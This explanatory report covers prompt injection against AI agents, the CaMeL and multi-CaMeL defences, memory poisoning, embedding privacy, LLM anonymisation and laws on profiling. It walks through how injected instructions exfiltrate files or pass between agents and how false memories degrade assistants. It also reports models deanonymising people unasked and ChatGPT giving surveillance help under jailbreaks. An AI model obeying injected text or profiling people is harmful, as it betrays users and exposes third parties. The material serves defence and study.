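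An outgoing channel can be hard to recognise, as the Memory Heist showed with ordinary links. Willison describes two more cases from 2026. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user without approval, and opening such an email could pass data to outside servers by loading images from them. Claude Cowork could contact only approved sites, but these included Anthropic's own file service, where an attacker could have the agent upload the victim's files to the attacker's account.

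In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. Willison approves of it because fixed rules enforce the limits, and an attacker can't change how those rules apply by manipulating the model. Injected text can still distort ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's security chief recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk, since it also removes some functions.

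Asking the user to approve each action protects less than it seems to. Willison describes a controlled study by Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, its programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission request, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the software decide whether to allow an action, would have blocked 89% of these commands. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's normal setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package.

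### Separating the plan from the data

The Rule of Two applies to the agent as a whole. A more precise method tracks each piece of data through the system, so an agent can have all three abilities but can't combine them in harmful ways.

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A planning model sees the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The planning model passes along the quarantined model's results without seeing them.

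Suppose the plumber writes, "Email the Hill Street quote to the architect. Her address is in the site notes." The planning model writes a plan to open the notes, get the address, open the quote and send it. Hidden text in the notes can't add a step such as sending the bank statement, because the planning model never reads the notes. But the hidden text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the quote goes to the attacker.

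Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind fixed this flaw in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The plumber's request would go through these steps:

1. The planning model sees only the request and writes it as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software without AI, runs the program. It opens the notes and labels their contents with their source.
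3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an email address. The interpreter gives the address the same label as the notes.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "send documents only to trusted addresses". This address came from the notes and isn't one the plumber has marked as trusted, so the interpreter asks the plumber first.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds of label. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the other marks it as public or secret. When the program combines several pieces of data, the result takes the strictest of their labels, so a summary of a public web page and a secret bank statement is secret.

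The design can also protect the user's privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that runs the planning model then never sees the user's documents.

FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also tracks labels and hides selected information from its planner. The paper reports that FIDES can do a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely, with a modest loss of usefulness.

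### What the separation costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in performance on AssetOpsBench, in which a main agent delegates questions about industrial equipment to four specialised agents. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points.

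Most of the failures happened because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can open a file, discover that it needs another one and fetch it, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already allows for it. CaMeL couldn't carry out a request to do whatever the manager's latest email asks, because the planning model never reads the email. In other failures, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

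Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. In their example, a main agent has a database agent fetch information about job applicants, then passes a summary to a notification agent, which is supposed to send it to a colleague. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents treat it as data and ignore it, but it reaches the notification agent inside a message from the main agent. The notification agent treats the main agent as its user, so it follows the instruction and also emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

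Their proof shows that untrusted text can become a command in any system of two or more agents where an agent can read such text and users can phrase requests freely. If the agent that reads the text can delegate to another agent, some request will make it put the text into the other agent's instructions. If it can't delegate, some agent above it can ask for the text and send it back as a new instruction.

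Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels to message each other. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps out anything that came from a tool. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 test cases per model, on a version of AgentDojo they adapted for teams of agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
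|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Multi-CaMeL lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed. The case for CaMeL therefore rests more on its design, which doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, than on the zeros in the table.

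The experiments ran without any policies about who may receive what. They tested whether an attacker could add a step to the plan, not whether they could change the address in a legitimate step. Policies would stop some of those changes, but would probably also block or delay more of the user's own requests. Somebody also has to write and update the policies, and people who get too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything.

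The labels can also be wrong. Suppose a program sets a value to 0 and changes it to 1 only if a confidential email mentions a diagnosis. Anyone who sees a final value of 0 learns that the email mentions no diagnosis, yet the interpreter may still label that value public. Garby and colleagues found this gap in CaMeL, and multi-CaMeL inherits it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, some of whose features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

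### Recording where a memory came from

Memory weakens the Rule of Two because the rule applies to a single session. An assistant might read a hostile web page in one session and private files in the next. If it saved a note about the page, the note can carry the attacker's text into the second session. The system therefore needs to record each note's origin, known as its provenance.

*MemLineage* (2026) signs every memory entry cryptographically and records which earlier entries the agent derived it from. This adds less than a millisecond per operation. The record of derivation matters because when an agent summarises a web page in its own words, the summary looks like the agent's own note.

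*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that even a record of what a note was derived from isn't enough, because an attacker may get the agent to drop the link to the original page. It proposes that trusted software record the true origin and that no later rewriting change the note's authority. It also criticises MemLineage for never letting legitimate information from an untrusted source lead to an action. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise uses the platform's own records, regardless of the note's wording, to decide what a memory may authorise.

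Correct labels don't prevent harm from false statements, which don't need to trigger any action. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plain false sentences, such as a wrong number of playlists, to an assistant's memory. They made up 1.2% of the stored text, but accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of prompt injections let through all 360 false memories. A false sentence looks like a true one, so the filter would have to know the answer already to catch it.

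Karunanidhi's system also prefers trusted memories when it retrieves notes. It gives each memory a score:

score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust

An untrusted memory ranks above a trusted one if its similarity to the question is higher by more than b/a times the difference in trust, where a is the weight on similarity and b is the weight on trust. At the default setting, that threshold was 0.175. The false memories echoed the wording of the questions, which made their similarity 0.32 higher, so the preference for trusted memories had no measurable effect.

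Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust until untrusted memories lost 0.245 points. Similarity could contribute at most 0.45 points, so an untrusted memory needed a similarity advantage of 0.54 (0.245/0.45) to make up the loss, which few could reach. With mostly harmless untrusted notes in the memory, accuracy under attack rose from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers themselves came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of them and accuracy fell to 4%. A user whose doctor writes by email would have this problem, because the right answer is in an untrusted email. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved notes may come from untrusted sources, but hasn't built such a system.

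Memory defences also affect users whom nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four of them on ordinary conversations. None measurably reduced accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points, and together they used 4.5% more tokens. One defence had a model judge each retrieved memory and drop suspicious ones. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and a blind check of 50 dropped memories found a good reason to drop only two. Another defence, a provenance check, never blocked anything because the test treated every message as coming from the user, so this result is weak evidence about its effect in real use.

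### Protecting stored embeddings and searches

Someone who steals a memory service's embeddings can reconstruct much of the original text. One proposed defence multiplies every embedding by a secret number. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, point out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each embedding to its usual length. Adding random noise works better, but enough noise to hide the text also makes searches return the wrong results.

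*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds most of its noise to the numbers in an embedding that reveal what the user wants to protect, such as health conditions. To find those numbers, the researchers compare the embeddings of sentences with and without words about the protected topic, and train a small network to identify which numbers differ. On six datasets, the method leaked less and kept the embeddings more useful than two forms of differential privacy that spread noise evenly.

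The method also has a formal guarantee, but it is weak for anything the user didn't name. Numbers that seem irrelevant to health may get about a thousandth of the usual noise, and they may reveal the user's religion or employer.

Feng and colleagues have a language model write several questions that a note could answer, then store the embeddings of those questions instead of the note's own. Text reconstructed from these embeddings overlapped with the original by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.34 when the attacker knew the defence and adapted to it. Searches worked about as well as before. But an attacker could still learn a secret despite the low overlap in words. For a note about asthma, one stored question might be "Which inhaler does the user take?", and recovering it would reveal the illness.

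A database shared by several groups of users also needs access control. Usually the software checks each user's permissions separately from the search, but some newer systems build the permissions into the embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) analyses such systems. One design marks each embedding's group by adding extra numbers that form a vector of length M. Ignoring a rescaling that doesn't affect the ranking, a query and a document from the same group score their ordinary similarity, which is at least −1, plus M². Documents from other groups score at most 1. If M² is greater than 2, documents from the user's own group therefore always rank first.

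The separation worked well in searches, but it didn't hide the data. Someone with a few hundred pairs of original and transformed embeddings could work out the transformation and recover the other originals. An ordinary user would need help from the database operator to get such pairs for another group. The operator alone could also exploit the structure that separates the groups, which can reveal which group a document belongs to.

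A question about a rare disease can add to a profile of the person who asks it. Private retrieval aims to find the right documents without showing the question to the company that holds them. Encryption allows this, but searching a whole collection in encrypted form is slow. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search first. The user's computer sends a short, deliberately blurred code, which the company uses to pick a few hundred to a few thousand candidates. The company then scores these against an encrypted version of the question, and the user opens the best ones without revealing which. On 2.68 million passages, this added 0.38 seconds, or 6.5%, to the time needed for an answer.

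Search quality depends heavily on how the code is blurred. The simplest method flips bits at random. At one privacy setting (ε = 16), it had to flip 46.1% of them, almost as many as a coin toss would, and search quality was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods that add noise before turning the embedding into bits scored 0.54. The formal guarantee alone rules out very little at that setting, since e¹⁶ is almost nine million. The code also hides only the details of a question. The company can still tell a medical question from a legal one, and hiding the topic would require running the encrypted search on the whole collection.

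### Limits across a whole conversation

UMPeek showed that an assistant's choices can reveal information about its user even with encryption and access control in place. The attack combines evidence from several answers, so a defence has to limit what those answers reveal together.

One defence that Li and colleagues tested limits the damage from an attack by keeping a running total of how far the agent's choices differ from those it would have made without the user model. It withholds further choices once the total passes a threshold. On one set of tasks, the agent scored 0.48 with this defence, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 with the two that check answers one at a time. On another set, the agent did much better with this defence than with one of those two.

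The comparison mattered more than the running total of differences. When the researchers removed the running total, UMPeek's score rose only from 0.179 to 0.190. When they removed the comparison, it rose to 0.242 and the agent did worse on all four sets of tasks. The comparison lets the defence leave alone the answers that anyone would have received, but the choices it withholds are the personalised ones, which are what the user wanted the assistant for.

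A developer could also have the agent use its full user model only when answering the user, and give everyone else just the facts a task requires. This might help against UMPeek, whose attacker is an outsider, but Li and colleagues didn't test it. It would not help when the task depends on the private fact, as when a caterer has to know that a guest is vegetarian.

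## What protects a person from being profiled?

Access controls and data labels protect information a system holds. They don't protect someone whose posts are public, because anyone can copy the posts and give them to a model. That person can change what they publish, hope the model refuses to profile them, or rely on platforms and laws to limit who collects the data and what they do with it.

### Rewriting a text against an attacker

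The usual way to anonymise a text is to run software that masks names, addresses, dates and similar details. One parent wrote, "Last night shift before half-term. The tram was full of football fans and I still had to get the kids their tea." The software would leave this post almost untouched because it names no person or place, but a model can narrow down the writer's city, age and job from it.

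Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) used this ability for defence in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*. One model plays the attacker, guessing the writer's attributes and explaining which clues it used. A second model removes those clues or makes them vaguer. The attacker then reads only the new version and guesses again. This continues until the attacker can't infer anything or the software reaches a set number of rounds.

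For the tram post, the attacker might first point to the tram, "half-term" and "tea". The second model could then write, "Last night shift before the school holidays. The journey was packed and I still had to get the kids their dinner." This no longer reveals the city, but the attacker would still infer that the writer is a parent who works nights. After another round, the post might read, "Last shift before a break. The journey was packed and I still had to cook." This version reveals very little, but it also omits the football fans, the children and much of the complaint.

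Staab and colleagues tested the method on the comments of 426 Reddit users, with GPT-4 as the final attacker. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's commercial masking tool. After three rounds of rewriting it guessed 45.3%, and after five rounds 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments for five rounds without seeing the attacker's explanations, the attacker's accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than with them.

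Precise facts were easiest to hide. After three rounds of rewriting, the attacker named the right city 1.3% of the time, but it still named the right country 46.1% of the time. Some of its correct guesses came from stereotypes. For example, it could infer that someone discussing lipstick was a woman even after the rewriting had removed every direct sign of the writer's sex.

Fifty people compared rewritten and masked versions of invented posts. They rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each version preserved the meaning. Rewritten posts scored 0.73 and masked ones 0.47. The score for rewritten posts fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three. The participants considered 93% of the rewritten posts usable in an online conversation, but only 37% of the masked ones.

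### Hiding more, or keeping more of the meaning

A writer who uses a commercial model for this has to send the private text to the company that runs it. A small model on the writer's own computer avoids this, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that the rewriting loop can ruin a text when it runs on such models.

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a model with 8 billion weights specifically for the job. During training, it writes eight versions of each text, and a frozen copy of the model plays the attacker and scores them. If the text has n attributes to hide, the attacker still makes a confident guess about k of them, and its average confidence in those guesses is c, the privacy score is

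0.7 × (1 − k/n) + 0.3 × (1 − c)

If a comment reveals four attributes and the attacker can still guess one after the rewriting, the score is 0.645 when the attacker's confidence is 0.6 and 0.765 when it is only 0.2. The second part of the formula raises the score when the attacker is less sure, even if it still guesses the attribute. Without that part, the model stopped hiding anything, and the attacker did as well as on the original texts.

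The formula counts wrong guesses as well as right ones. When the researchers penalised only correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead the attacker used in training, and a stronger attacker still guessed correctly on harder texts. The training also rejects versions that are much shorter or longer than the original or that score too low on quality, because the model could otherwise achieve perfect privacy by returning an empty post.

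*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents IntentAnony, a system designed to anonymize a text while keeping what the writer needs to say. Someone asking how to manage diabetes on night shifts has to mention both, but not the tram they take or their children's ages. The system first works out the purpose of the text, then collects the clues to each personal attribute and decides how much of that attribute the text must reveal to serve its purpose. It removes or blurs only the clues that aren't needed.

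The table compares both methods with the original loop. The first four figures in each row are the shares of attributes an attacker guessed correctly, and the last two are a model's ratings, from 0 to 1, of how much meaning survived. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh ran the loop with Claude Haiku 4.5, and Shen and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Test | Original | Masked | Loop | New method | Meaning, loop | Meaning, new method |
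|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP, invented comments | 62.0% | 61.0% | 36.5% | 26.0% | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GRASP, harder texts | 78.1% | 73.4% | 45.4% | 37.9% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| IntentAnony, Reddit-style questions and answers | 65.0% | 41.1% | 36.5% | 35.3% | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| IntentAnony, invented comments | 60.7% | 49.9% | 33.4% | 41.0% | 0.85 | 0.98 |

GRASP hides more than the loop but loses more of the meaning. With further rounds, it cut the attacker's accuracy to 19.5% on the first set, but the meaning score fell to 0.42. IntentAnony preserves almost all of the meaning but hides less than the loop on invented comments. Neither method helped much with income, which the attacker guessed correctly about as often after GRASP as before. Income has only a few possible values in these tests, so an attacker can often guess it correctly with little evidence.

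Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained GRASP to hide eight attributes and didn't test it on others, such as health or political views. The experiments also used fairly short texts. Staab and colleagues put the cost of a round with GPT-4 at up to $0.035 per comment. At that rate, five rounds on 857 posts and comments, the average in AutoProfiler's Reddit test, would cost up to about $150. The user would still have to replace the old posts, and copies that other people already made would keep the original wording.

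### Clues that a web search can match

Hiding a person's age, job and region doesn't necessarily hide their identity. An interviewee who describes an unusual research project may be identifiable from that alone, and research projects aren't among the eight standard attributes.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested rewriting on 53 interviews published by Anthropic, all of which an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. Three models with web search tried to identify the interviewees from the altered transcripts. Depending on the model, they identified 26 to 40 interviewees after name masking and 10 to 12 after rewriting with the loop devised by Staab and colleagues.

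Their own system, AURA, decides what to hide separately for each text. A model with web search lists details that could identify this particular speaker, in addition to the standard attributes. After the rewriting loop runs, the software compares the result with the original and blanks out only the passages that changed. A model then suggests several ways to fill the blanks, and the software picks the version that leaks least, preferring the more informative one in a tie. With AURA, the attackers identified between 0 and 7 of the 53.

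The researchers also measured how useful the transcripts remained by checking whether a reader could still recover combinations of facts about the speakers and their views. Masked transcripts kept 95.6% of this information, the older loop kept 66.3%, and AURA kept 72.0% to 76.1%. A differentially private method, which replaces words at random within a mathematical limit, prevented every identification at its strictest setting but kept none of the information. At its loosest setting, it kept 59.3%, and the attackers identified 4 to 10 people.

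AURA isn't guaranteed to protect against a stronger search agent. The researchers couldn't confirm the identities with the interviewees, so they relied on experts' judgments of the original matches. A writer can run AURA's rewriting model on their own computer, but the step that looks for identifying details uses web search, so clues from the text may leave the computer.

Another option is to insert false details. Wen and Li replaced identifying facts in 143 of their invented interviews with plausible false ones, changing less than 1% of the characters. The average success rate of 12 attack set-ups fell from 75.1% to 34.2%. Masking names instead lowered it to 62.0%. Several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details could also lead an attacker to an innocent stranger, and they make the text unreliable for anyone who needs it to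 be accurate.

### Text that makes the attacker's model refuse

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects a text before its author posts it. One part of the system, TRACE, improves the rewriting loop by measuring which words a model relies on most when it guesses an attribute. GPT-4o correctly guessed 71.2% of the attributes from one set of invented comments. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the comments, that fell to 39.1% with the older loop and 28.4% with TRACE. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, the two methods worked about equally well against the same attacker.

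The other part leaves the writer's words unchanged and adds a short string at the end. Software searches for a string that makes a model decline to answer questions about the writer. The string works on the same principle as an adversarial example, but it benefits the writer. It cut the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 from 53.7% to 1.7%. Qwen2.5 tended to answer anyway, so the researchers used strings that steered it to wrong answers, which cut its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%.

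These near-zero results are much less useful than they look. The search needs the probabilities the attacker's model gives to each token, so the researchers couldn't use it on the GPT and Gemini models they tested. A string made for one Llama model also worked on some related ones, but an attacker can switch to a different model or delete the odd text at the end of a post. As with prompt injection, the attacker acts after the defender and can adapt to whatever the author has published.

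### When a model refuses to help

Developers can also train or instruct their models to refuse to profile people. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested ChatGPT with 110 requests for help with surveillance, made through its public website between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plainly worded requests and 40 of the 55 that used jailbreak techniques.

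Seventeen of the 110 requests concerned individuals, such as how to find out where someone lives or who runs an anonymous account. Nine of these were plain requests and eight were jailbreak-style. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 12 of the 17 (70.6%). An answer counted if it explained how to do something or supplied code for it, whether or not the method would have worked on a real person. One researcher judged the answers, and an automated classifier with a stricter standard counted 10 of the 17.

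Hussain warns that her rates describe only this set of requests, so 70.6% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with such requests in general. She refined the requests after a pilot test, kept jailbreak techniques that had worked in it, and ran each request once. The study is better evidence of what the answers contained. Some answers explained the method despite beginning with a refusal or ending with a remark about privacy law, so a count of refusals would overstate the protection.

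Models have also cooperated with researchers' attempts to deanonymise people. The agents that Ko and colleagues tested linked records to people without being asked, and did so more often when asked. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash in 2,862 attempts to identify interviewees, and saw no refusals.

When Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify the speaker, the average success rate of their 12 set-ups fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting named nobody in 143 interviews, but Llama 4 Maverick still named someone in 139.

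In 37% of the cases where a model declined to name anyone, the person's name had already appeared in its search results, and in 58% the model still described the person in detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the right name, but its searches returned the right person for 62% of the interviews. A user may be able to identify the person by reading the search log or typing the description into a search engine.

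Refusal is harder still when no single request reveals the purpose. The deanonymisation pipeline built by Lermen and colleagues summarises, searches and ranks. Recruiters summarise careers, shops search for duplicate customer records, and librarians rank likely matches for a query. Each step on its own looks like a normal task, and a model that refused them all would be useless to people who do this work honestly. Lermen and colleagues are therefore pessimistic about whether AI companies can detect and block this kind of misuse.

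An AI company can look at an account's activity as a whole, which may show a pattern that no single message does. Hussain cites a case from February 2025, when OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media. Reviewing accounts doesn't work against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

### Limiting what can be collected

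An attacker can't match an account to a name without a list of candidates. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how quickly anyone can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would hinder someone searching a whole forum, such as a fraudster looking for any profitable victim. They would do much less against a stalker, who may need only one person's posts and a web search, and they can't protect data that others have already copied.

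Someone building a profile can also buy information from data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell personal information. California's Delete Act created a single place where residents can ask every registered broker to delete their records. The service opened in January 2026, and since 1 August brokers have had to check it at least every 45 days. But California's definition of personal information leaves out much lawfully public information, such as property records, and the act doesn't cover what a company collects from its own customers.

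In the European Union, people can ask any organisation to erase their data under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The organisation may refuse in some cases, such as when a law requires it to keep the records. Deleting a record may leave behind what a system inferred from it, as the audit of assistants' memories suggested.

Data that nobody keeps can't leak or be used to infer things about someone later. Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Individuals can apply the same idea by using separate accounts for separate subjects, deleting old posts and leaving out details that a story doesn't need. But they can't control what friends, employers or newspapers publish about them.

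### What the law says about profiling

Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, finances, interests, behaviour or movements. It covers guesses as well as recorded facts, so using a model to infer a forum user's income from their posts counts as profiling if the user is identifiable. The GDPR allows profiling, but an organisation needs a legal basis for it, and stricter conditions apply to data on matters such as health, religion and political opinions. Article 14 generally requires organisations that obtain a person's data from another source to tell that person, usually within a month.

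Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A typical example is a bank letting software reject loan applications. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement and contest the result.

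The word "solely" may let a company avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But many harmful uses of a profile, such as writing a convincing phishing email, involve no formal decision, so Article 22 offers little help against them. The GDPR also doesn't apply to purely personal activity, which may include privately looking up a former partner.

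Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The article also prohibits using AI to build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras.

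Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and violators can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The scraping ban covers faces, not text, so it doesn't prohibit a program that collects someone's posts into a dossier. Hussain points out that the act regulates surveillance systems once they are in use but may not address chatbots that explain how to build them.

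Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR covers much intelligence work. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR doesn't apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, which include national security. Police forces follow a separate EU directive with its own limits on automated decisions.

### Buying data, and the dispute over domestic surveillance

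American rules focus more on who may buy data. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts sales of Americans' bulk sensitive data, such as health records and precise locations, to China, Russia and four other countries. The rule doesn't stop American agencies from buying the same data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company, but agencies have bought location data from brokers without one. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have prohibited such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

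This gap was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in early 2026. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can already buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Limiting the government to lawful uses would therefore not rule out mass profiling.

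The department argued that the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

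OpenAI made its own agreement with the department in February. According to Hussain, it prohibits mass domestic surveillance through contract terms and by keeping the models on cloud servers, where the company retains some control over them. How much this protects people depends on what the parties count as mass surveillance and on whether anyone outside a classified system can check compliance. It also covers only OpenAI's models, and an agency could run an open-weight model without agreeing to similar terms.
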